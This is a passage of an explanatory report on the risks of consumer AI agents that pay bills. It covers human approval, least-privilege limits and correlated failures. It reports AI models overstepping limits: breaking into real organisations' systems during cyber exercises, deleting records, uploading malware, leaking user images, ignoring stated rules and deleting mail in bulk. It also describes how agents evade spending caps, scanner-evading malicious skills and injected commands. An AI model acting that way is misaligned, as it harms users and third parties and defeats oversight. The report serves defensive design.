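Anthropic's evidence on the cause is more mixed. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, and found no single cause in their training. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, but this tendency did not become more common during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Bengio's explanation may account for some of OpenAI's incidents but not Anthropic's.

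The four incidents in Anthropic's assessment had a common human cause. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but the company shared its name with the fictional target, and the model assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also attacked outside systems, after failing to find a way to abandon the task.

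Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it relied too much on what the models wrote.

The main evidence for this change of view is an experiment in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered what they could see. When Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model had stopped on its own during the real incident, but it continued in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic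 added clues that nobody had authorised it. Stating limits clearly can therefore help with some models, as it did for the email assistants in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests.

Other episodes became public without the companies' help. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki for software developers, and that the company then acknowledged it had not made the episode public. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits. The published cases are therefore a selection, and nobody outside the companies can tell how representative they are.

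### How common overreach is

Mills (2026) reported the largest number of incidents in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, which Axios published in late September. Her unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Some occurred in the real world and others in internal testing, including tests where the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Many attempts failed, and most episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm.

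This total is hard to interpret without the number of runs it came from. Mills reports that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 50,000 episodes came from 500,000 runs, models misbehaved in one run out of ten. If they came from a billion runs, which is possible given the size of OpenAI's review, the rate was one in 20,000. The first rate would be alarming in a product that pays bills, while the second might be better than many people manage.

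Incident counts also depend on what is treated as one episode. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 19 unauthorised actions by models that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. Mythos accounted for 17 of them, and they included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. But the researchers said that all 19 came from a few connected behaviours, so a database could record them as 19 incidents or as two or three.

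Anthropic gives clearer figures for its own incidents. Its first review covered 141,006 cybersecurity runs and, according to TechSpot, found six (about one in 23,500) in which Claude had broken into an outside organisation's systems. The company later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious.

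These rates are low partly because most runs never gave a model the chance to attack a real company by mistake. When Anthropic recreated those circumstances in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In every case they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one. But the gap between one in 23,500 and 30% is so large that an average over all runs is a poor guide to what an agent will do in a difficult situation. Similarly, when Wang, Alam and colleagues removed the hazard from their tests, almost all of the harm disappeared.

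A low average rate of overreach is therefore little reassurance to a household. Its agent may work for years without meeting a situation that could lead it to overreach. If it meets one, such as a bill due today and a bank login that no longer works, it could be far more likely to look for another way in than its record suggests.

### Do these cases apply to consumer agents?

Such incidents should be less common in products people can buy. The agents that broke into the Medicare portal and attacked companies in Anthropic's exercises were running without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company ran its models this way to measure their capabilities. Anthropic also found that the current cyberattack filters in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the current filter that checks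 autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

These results are encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own safeguards on incidents it already knew about, which is easier than catching new ones. Monitoring can also fail when it relies on an agent's own account of what it is doing.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is a reasonable conclusion from its own incidents, in which the models were told to break into a computer and went after the wrong one. It fits OpenAI's cases less well. The Medicare agent was researching health spending, and the model that downloaded the hospital bed data was also doing research. Forlini describes another that was looking up public data and ended up changing an organisation's live systems. People give consumer agents requests like these every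 day. The Medicare model lacked safeguards, which may explain why nothing stopped it but not why it tried to get in.

Agents do overreach outside tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 24 incidents from public sources in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR believes that most occurred in real use. But 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, so they reflect what two companies noticed and chose to publish. Some probably involved the companies' own staff, who often have early access to new models. The collection is good evidence that safeguards don't prevent all overreach in real use, but it can't be used to estimate how often a customer should expect it.

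Mills also reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Those users had not given an agent access to anything, and no settings on an agent of their own would have protected them.

The safeguards on consumer products are also poorly matched to household risks, because they mainly look for signs of hacking. The Medicare agent had to get past a barrier before it could do anything unauthorised, but a bill-paying agent with the customer's full bank login does not, and neither did Operator when it bought the eggs. If the bill-paying agent moves money out of savings to cover a bill, or renews an insurance policy the customer had meant to cancel, it uses the same buttons as it would for an authorised payment.

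For the same reason, a customer can't rely on telling the agent what not to do. Clear limits made Opus 4.7 behave better in Anthropic's reruns, but Yue's agent lost an instruction that was also clear. A payment cap set at the bank would still apply if the agent lost track of it.

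## How one fault harms many people at once

A payment cap protects one household from its own agent, but the company behind the agent may run the same model, instructions and software for millions of households. An error that is rare for each household can happen every day across the service, and some faults will reach many customers at once.

### The same average, but a much worse day

Suppose an agent makes one serious error, such as paying the wrong account, in every 100,000 tasks. A household with ten bills a month would have about a 1.2% chance of such an error in ten years, which many people would accept. If a company's agents carried out ten million tasks a day, they would make 100 such errors a day, or 36,500 a year.

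Errors with the same average rate may be scattered, or they may arrive together because they share a cause, which is known as correlated failure. Each pattern in this table averages 100 errors a day.

| What goes wrong | How often | Errors on such a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fail independently | Every day | About 100 |
| A fault affects 1% of tasks | One day in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| A fault affects every task | One day in 100,000 | 10 million |

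A household's chance of an error is the same in all three rows, but its chance of getting help depends on how many others are affected at once. A large bank can look into 100 disputed payments in a day. With 100,000, most customers would have to wait, and some of the money would be gone before anyone tried to recover it. However, a fault that affects 100,000 people in the same way is easier to prove than an odd payment seen by only one customer.

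Nobody could check all of these tasks first. Checking ten million tasks a day at three minutes each, as in the earlier bill example, would take 500,000 hours a day, or the full-time work of 62,500 people. The harm from a shared fault therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts. If a fault affects 1% of tasks and the company stops it within 45 minutes, about 3,100 tasks go wrong. If the company takes 54 days, as OpenAI did to find and document the Medicare breach, 5.4 million tasks go wrong.

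### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, ran for about 45 minutes and caused a loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to one computer that a technician missed.

While Knight was updating the software that sent orders to the stock exchanges, the technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on, so when orders for a new trading programme arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signalled to Power Peg when it had filled an order, and had not retested the program, so Power Peg kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer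 orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

Knight had several chances to prevent this or limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started running on those too.

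Knight used fixed rules here rather than AI, but the lack of controls would be just as dangerous with an AI agent. A spending limit that only appears on someone's screen won't stop a payment, and people who don't yet understand a fault can make it worse.

### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which tried to recover welfare overpayments, also used fixed rules rather than AI. Its software did what the government intended, but the calculation was wrong.

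Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, while the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The scheme used income averaging, which spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000. Someone with steady wages would show no gap. The method therefore repeated the same error, mainly for people with irregular work.

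The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each, and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

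People had to disprove these debts themselves. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so they could need payslips several years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that some could not respond at all because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Markers on some people's files should have exempted them or got them extra help, but the department applied the markers inconsistently, and they often lapsed.

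The government had plenty of warning. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government announced it would stop relying solely on averaging. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the method during that time, but each decision settled only one person's case, and the department continued to use averaging on everyone else.

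### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

AI caused part, but not all, of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority, which paid parents an allowance for childcare, used a self-learning model to help decide which applications to check. The model learned from applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had factored in whether applicants were Dutch citizens, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory.

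Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and the tax authority read the law to mean that anyone who couldn't prove they had paid their full share must return the whole year's allowance. This reading, not the model, determined what parents owed, and a small gap in the paperwork could lead to a debt of tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted it until 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month over the scandal, which had harmed tens of thousands of parents.

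People reviewed the model's choices, but the model gave them only a score, without reasons. An official who opens a file marked high risk may search it harder, and under such strict rules a small gap was enough to confirm the suspicion. If a model learns from that result, its first mistake makes another more likely.

### What carries over to agents

Of these cases, Knight's loss is the closest to what could happen with a consumer agent, because a company can update an agent for all its customers overnight and the agent can act before anyone notices a problem. The two benefits scandals are more relevant to institutions. An agent working through a welfare department's records could send 400,000 people a demand for repayment, which a household's agent can't do, though it can waste the household's money. If officials had told an agent to average incomes, it might have pointed out that the method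 was wrong, but this might not have stopped them, since tribunals had already pointed it out.

Fixed rules are also easier to challenge than an agent's decisions. Anyone with the tax figures could redo a Robodebt calculation and show the mistake. An agent may handle the same bill differently on two occasions, so a customer who tries to reproduce an error may see the agent get it right.

This variation and the use of agents from different companies could make failures less uniform, but the available evidence is not encouraging. In the incidents Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt, the situation mattered far more than the choice of model, and the most effective emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests usually worked on other companies' models too. Both experiments concentrated on situations where agents were likely to fail, so everyday mistakes may overlap less. Still, a household that switches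 to another company's agent may remain exposed to the same fault.

### One theft that exposed hundreds of firms

Customers can share a risk even if their agents make no mistakes. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on other companies' websites. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Drift held access tokens for their data.

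Salesloft said an intruder got into its account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). From 8 to 18 August, the intruder copied large amounts of data from many companies and searched it for passwords and keys that might open further systems, according to Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations the theft might have affected.

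One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. The text contained 104 Cloudflare access tokens, which the company replaced after finding no sign of misuse. Because customers sometimes paste such tokens into support requests, a break-in at Salesloft could expose the credentials of people who had never dealt with Salesloft and had no reason to know it had access to their messages.

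The theft did not depend on AI, and an ordinary chatbot with the same connections would have exposed the same data. But an agent needs connections to be useful. A company that pays bills for a million households could hold access tokens for a million mailboxes and bank accounts. Narrow permissions would limit what a thief could do in each account, but they wouldn't reduce the number of accounts exposed by a single theft.

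Two similar breaches in autumn 2026 reached only a small share of each service's customers. In October, a breach at the coding agent OpenCode may have exposed 1.4% of users' keys to services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). In November, the document service Notion warned that intruders at one of its AI suppliers, Fireworks AI, had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Most of the transcripts were "unattributable" (Arghire, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, 2026), which may protect the people in them but could also make those people harder to warn.

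### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

A fault in an add-on can also harm everyone who installs it. Users of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, can get add-ons called skills from a public marketplace, ClawHub. In early 2026, publishing a skill there required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Koi had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%. Of these, 335 used the same trick. Their instructions listed another program as a requirement, and users who followed them installed software that steals data from Macs. Later counts were higher. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a scan that found more than 824 malicious skills among over 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives a total of at least 1,184, published by twelve accounts, one of which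 published 677. These figures don't measure how many people the skills harmed, and download numbers are little help because the attackers inflated them.

ClawHub then started scanning skills automatically. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills that the scans had failed to block between February and May. In one, the publisher had added 22 megabytes of padding after the malicious command, making the file too big for many scanners to process.

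Another of the five, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser. Whenever someone used it, the agent downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice from every installed copy by editing that one list.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the marketplace's three scanners disagreed about 38% of the 61,990 skills they all checked. In a smaller set that people also reviewed, each scanner caught between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged. The reviewers flagged anything that seemed to need a closer look, so the scanners may do better on outright malware. Buyers can't rely on other users' opinions either, because 78% of skills had no stars or comments.

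Skills from honest authors can also expose people, though counts of known flaws overstate the danger. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March for *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. About half of the skills whose outside code they could check relied on a version with a known flaw, but an agent's input could reach the flaw in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

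Li and colleagues also had a live agent use 200 skills that their tools had flagged, and gave it material containing an attacker's commands. The agent ran the attacker's command in 48.5% of cases, nearly always because of how it started the skill. For example, an agent might copy a city's name from a web page into the command that starts a travel skill. If an attacker has put a command where the name should be, the computer can run it before the skill starts. The attacker's command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of cases. Li and colleagues recommend that agent software stop passing this text through the part of the computer that interprets commands, which would protect people whichever of these skills they had installed.

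### What a central operator can fix

Shared systems have the advantage that the vendor can repair a fault once for everyone. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without customers having to install anything, and Salesloft revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. If 700 firms had each built a chat tool with its own flaw, each would have had to find and fix that flaw itself, and some never would have.

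Central monitoring can also find faults that no single customer could recognise. Suppose the company with ten million tasks a day checks a random 10,000 of them, which would take about 63 people at three minutes a task. A fault affecting 1% of tasks would appear about 100 times in the first day's sample, while an error that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would appear about once every ten days. Sampling is therefore poor at finding scattered errors, but it quickly finds the large shared faults that do the most damage in a day.

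Manual administration also produces errors, which can be harder to find because they are less uniform. A clerk who misunderstands a rule may apply it wrongly for years without anyone comparing their cases with a colleague's. A hundred clerks who each make mistakes in 1% of their cases harm as many people as a system that makes mistakes in 1% of the same cases. Knight's loss itself began when someone copying new code to its servers by hand missed one. Software would probably have copied the code to all of them.

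But central control helps only if the people in charge use it in time. Officials could have stopped Robodebt years earlier and chose not to. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days after the intruder had copied Cloudflare's data, and Cloudflare learned that it was a victim three days after that.

Companies can limit the damage by giving an update to a few customers first. The fault in the table's second row would have caused 1,000 errors in a day instead of 100,000 if only 1% of customers had received the update behind it. This works only if the trial includes the situation that triggers the fault. Knight also installed its new code in stages, starting on 27 July, but the orders that set off Power Peg did not arrive until 1 August.

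## What human approval catches and what it costs

Customers can decide how closely to oversee what an agent does for them, though they can't control how the company updates it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found at least four forms of oversight among software developers who use agents: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. Another common form is the approval prompt, a request that the user confirm an action before the agent carries it out.

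### Five ways to oversee one bill

The table applies each form of oversight to the earlier electricity bill example. In that example, a perfect agent saved four minutes before any checking, and a proper check took three minutes. The table assumes that the agent takes 12 actions and that a routine prompt takes ten seconds to read.

| Form of oversight | What it could catch | What it could miss | Time it uses |
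|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A wrong payee, amount or account | Whatever the customer approves without reading | About five minutes, more than the agent saves |
| Approving a plan | A misunderstood task, such as paying the gas bill | A wrong account number, which the agent hasn't read yet | Half a minute |
| Setting limits in advance | A payment above the limit or to a stranger | A second payment of the same bill, if it fits the limit | Ten minutes once |
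| Watching and interrupting | A visible detour, such as opening the savings account | A wrong payment that takes one click | As long as the agent works |
| Reviewing afterwards | Any wrong payment on the bank statement | Mail the agent read or passed on | About a minute |

Approving only the payment would leave the one-minute saving from the earlier example. Approving a plan or setting a limit takes less of the customer's time because they can then do something else while the agent works. But the customer approves the plan before the agent has opened the email, and "pay this month's electricity bill" is a sensible plan whether the bill is real or forged. Reviewing the statement would reveal the forgery, but only after the money had left the account.

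### How often people click yes

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to about 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

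Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when needed, and argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. The numbers are consistent with such a shift, but they don't show that interrupting works. Only 32% of interruptions supplied corrections or missing context, while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. And programmers can test code by running it, but a customer can't test a payment before making it.

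Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. To test for it, the company had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of those testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

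Anthropic had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their bank accounts should do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were low throughout.

Many users switch approval prompts off. About 48% of those who run Claude Code from the command line had a standing rule that allowed any command, or nearly any. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent approve actions automatically. Without automatic approval, users could face hundreds of prompts in one session.

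A household would have similar reasons to stop reading the prompts. Ten bills a month at 12 actions each would produce 1,440 prompts a year, which would take four hours to read at ten seconds each. If the agent gets 99.9% of its steps right, only one or two of those prompts would concern a mistake. Someone who approved every prompt without reading it would get the same result as a careful reader more than 99% of the time, and would see little reason to change the habit until it caused a loss.

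Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, particularly under time pressure. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust. An agent would therefore be wrong to treat a run of quick approvals as permission to ask less often.

### Errors that look like success

People also miss errors when they are trying to find them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested for it in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), with 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks using a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements in two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

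They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result as 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks where they dealt with the fault took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Some of the extra time went on repairs, so the difference overstates the time careful reading takes. Still, paying the bill by hand takes only five minutes, as long as the difference itself.

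A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a customer who catches one bad payment may be less watchful a few good payments later. Programming skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with agents made no clear difference. Although most adults can read a bill better than a beginner reads code, a wrong payment has the main feature of a hidden fault, because the bank's confirmation page looks the same whoever receives the money.

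In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people use websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share data. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, often because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. But they were slightly worse at noticing the manipulation, because they looked mainly at what the agent had chosen. One said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Participants were glad to let the agent fill in forms but wanted to make decisions about money themselves.

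People who approve an agent's plan before it runs may trust a flawed one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people in which the agent's plan for one task, repaying $12,000 of credit card debt, had flaws. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 79% and 89% of people trusted it. Letting people edit plans tended to make the flawless ones slightly worse. Approving each step clearly helped in only one of the six tasks, a trip to Japan for which the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. It raised that task's success rate from 6% to 23% when people couldn't edit the plan.

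The experiment used GPT-3.5, so its success rates are long out of date, but people may be just as ready to trust a plausible plan today. Claude Code users do reject 39% of the plans they see, but they may often do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a mistake.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive person can judge only what is on the screen. In 31 of the file reports, the approval prompt showed the user too little. For example, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that starts a script, but not what the script will do.

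A summary in plain words is easier to read but can hide more. The agent writes it from the same text it used to choose its actions, so if it mistook a forged account number for a real one, the summary will repeat the mistake. A summary also has to leave things out, and it will probably omit details the agent treated as unimportant when it acted.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies, each with 12 people, in which some users missed the mistakes of an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. In another task, a user read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping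 cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

In the second study, people judged finished work from different kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% from a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two formats, so the comparison is rough. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the steps had seemed reasonable, which suggests that a tidy account of the steps can mislead. The third study tested an improved display based on the list. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

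For a payment, the prompt should therefore show the amount, the account number and whether the customer has paid that account before. The bank's software can take these from the payment order, so they would be correct even if the agent described the payment wrongly.

### Who enforces the rule

Someone can write "ask me before you pay anything" in the agent's instructions, or the bank's software can hold every payment until the customer confirms it. An agent can lose an instruction, as Yue's did before it cleared her inbox. Wang, Alam and colleagues found that a reminder helped little in tests where their models had repeatedly caused harm. The models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions without the reminder, and in 67% to 80% when the user's message restated the rule. In a separate test, 39 of 50 agents that lacked a key they needed for their work posted on a shared message board despite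 a rule against messaging one another.

Agents can also misjudge when to ask. *CONTRA* (2026), a study of personal agents under different settings, found that agents sometimes interpreted vague instructions in extreme ways and deleted files or messages in bulk without checking first. Agents running in the background generally avoided contacting the user, even though that is when the user is least likely to be watching. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* had refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach.

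A hold enforced by software avoids these problems, but only if it ties each approval to what the person approved. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested a tool whose description changed after the user had accepted it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the software stored only the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it checked that the description was unchanged. By the same logic, approval to pay the electricity company should cover one account number and lapse if that number changes.

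Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model that can block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a bad action. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed.

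An automated check is not subject to fatigue, but it can lack the information it needs to judge a request. Given a request to pay the electricity bill and an account number the user never mentioned, the check could not tell whether the number came from a real bill. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Asking only when it matters

Asking users to confirm actions frequently can prevent useful work as well as harm. In an experiment by Wang, Alam and colleagues, a simulated user stopped all harm, but with that user one model, GPT-5.6-luna, finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence.

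Graded approval is meant to keep most of the protection with less effort by requiring approval only for actions that could do lasting damage. In its automatic mode, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely and make edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually reverse. It sends riskier actions to the second model. A household could use a similar scheme, with the bank and the mail provider enforcing it.

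| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Reading a bill or filing a receipt | No prompt |
| Paying a known account up to $200, once a month | No prompt, but a notice from the bank |
| Paying more than that | A prompt |
| Paying a new or changed account | A prompt, then a day's delay before the money leaves |
| Sending information to a new address | A prompt |
| Deleting mail | A prompt, then 30 days in the trash |

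If one bill in 20 needs a prompt, a customer with ten bills a month would see six payment prompts a year and spend 18 minutes checking them properly. An agent that saves four minutes a bill before checking would save the customer 462 minutes a year overall, compared with 120 minutes if the customer checked every payment.

Rare prompts won't guarantee attention, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. A prompt that appears every other month and warns that the account number has changed gives people a better reason to look, but none of these experiments tested one that rare. *Let the Agent Do It* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

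Delaying a payment by one day gives the customer time to cancel it, when it might otherwise be hard to recover. This works only if they hear about the payment in time, through a channel the agent doesn't control. An agent with permission to tidy the inbox could archive the bank's email, so a notice in the bank's own app would be safer. The delay could also mean a late fee if the bill is due that day.

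Customers may also need help choosing the limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some people approved each action and others wrote rules beforehand. Those who approved each action let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. In an initial sample of 94 people, written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points. Still, the result is a reason for banks to offer cautious limits that customers can loosen, instead of asking customers to write their own from scratch.

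### Staying under the limit

An attacker who guesses the limit can stay below it. If the only rule is a $200 cap on each payment, a false invoice for $190 goes through without a prompt, and ten of them take $1,900. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested software checks such as spending caps and lists of permitted actions, and 26 of 730 sessions ended in harm. When they altered the tests to get around those checks, 98 of 352 sessions did. The alterations that succeeded typically changed the form of an action but not its effect.

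The solution is to limit who the agent can pay and how much it can pay in total, as well as the size of each payment. Under the scheme in the table, the agent could send $190 without asking for approval only to an account the customer had paid before. To collect the money, the attacker would have to control that account or persuade the customer to approve a new one. A monthly cap on the agent's total payments would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the attack.

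The attacker might then try to get the agent to save a new payee or raise the limit, so those changes need the customer's approval at the bank even though they move no money. Thefts of $190 from each of 100,000 households would still total $19 million, and probably only central monitoring would reveal the pattern. A payment limit also doesn't protect privacy, since a single email can disclose a person's entire medical history.

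## Restricting what the agent is able to do

Approval prompts work only if a person notices that something is wrong. Ordinary software can instead make certain actions impossible, even when an email has deceived the model. The difficulty is blocking harmful actions without blocking too many useful ones.

### Giving an agent only what it needs

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access it needs for its current task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which developers can apply this rule to an agent. The example below shows how these levels might apply to the electricity bill.

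| Level | What the rule limits | For the electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent has | Mail search and payments, but no way to send mail |
| Steps | When it can use each tool | No payment until it has found a bill |
| Details | Recipients, amounts and files | Only the electricity company's account, up to $200 |
| Data | How much a tool returns | The bill, without the rest of the inbox |
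| Delegation | What it can pass to another agent | A helper that reads the bill can't pay it |

Most agents get far more access than this. On GitHub, where programmers store code, one common type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can open. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives this example and also cites a test with 544 scenarios. Six of the 11 agents tested chose a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases. Developers therefore can't rely on an agent to ignore access it doesn't need. They often grant too much access because they don't know what people will ask a general assistant to do. Limits are easier to write for a bill-paying agent because it does much the same job every month.

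OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that work for only one task and soon expire. If PocketOS had used them, the token its coding agent found in an unrelated file would probably have been useless.

The guide also describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a new contract. OpenAI recommends tying an agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

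Isolated execution means running the agent in a closed environment, often called a sandbox, that contains only the files and connections it needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a research assistant whose browser has none of the user's saved logins. A malicious web page could still mislead the assistant, but it would not be logged in to the user's bank. An agent that pays bills needs access to the bank, but isolation can still keep it away from tax files, photos and other accounts.

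### The Rule of Two

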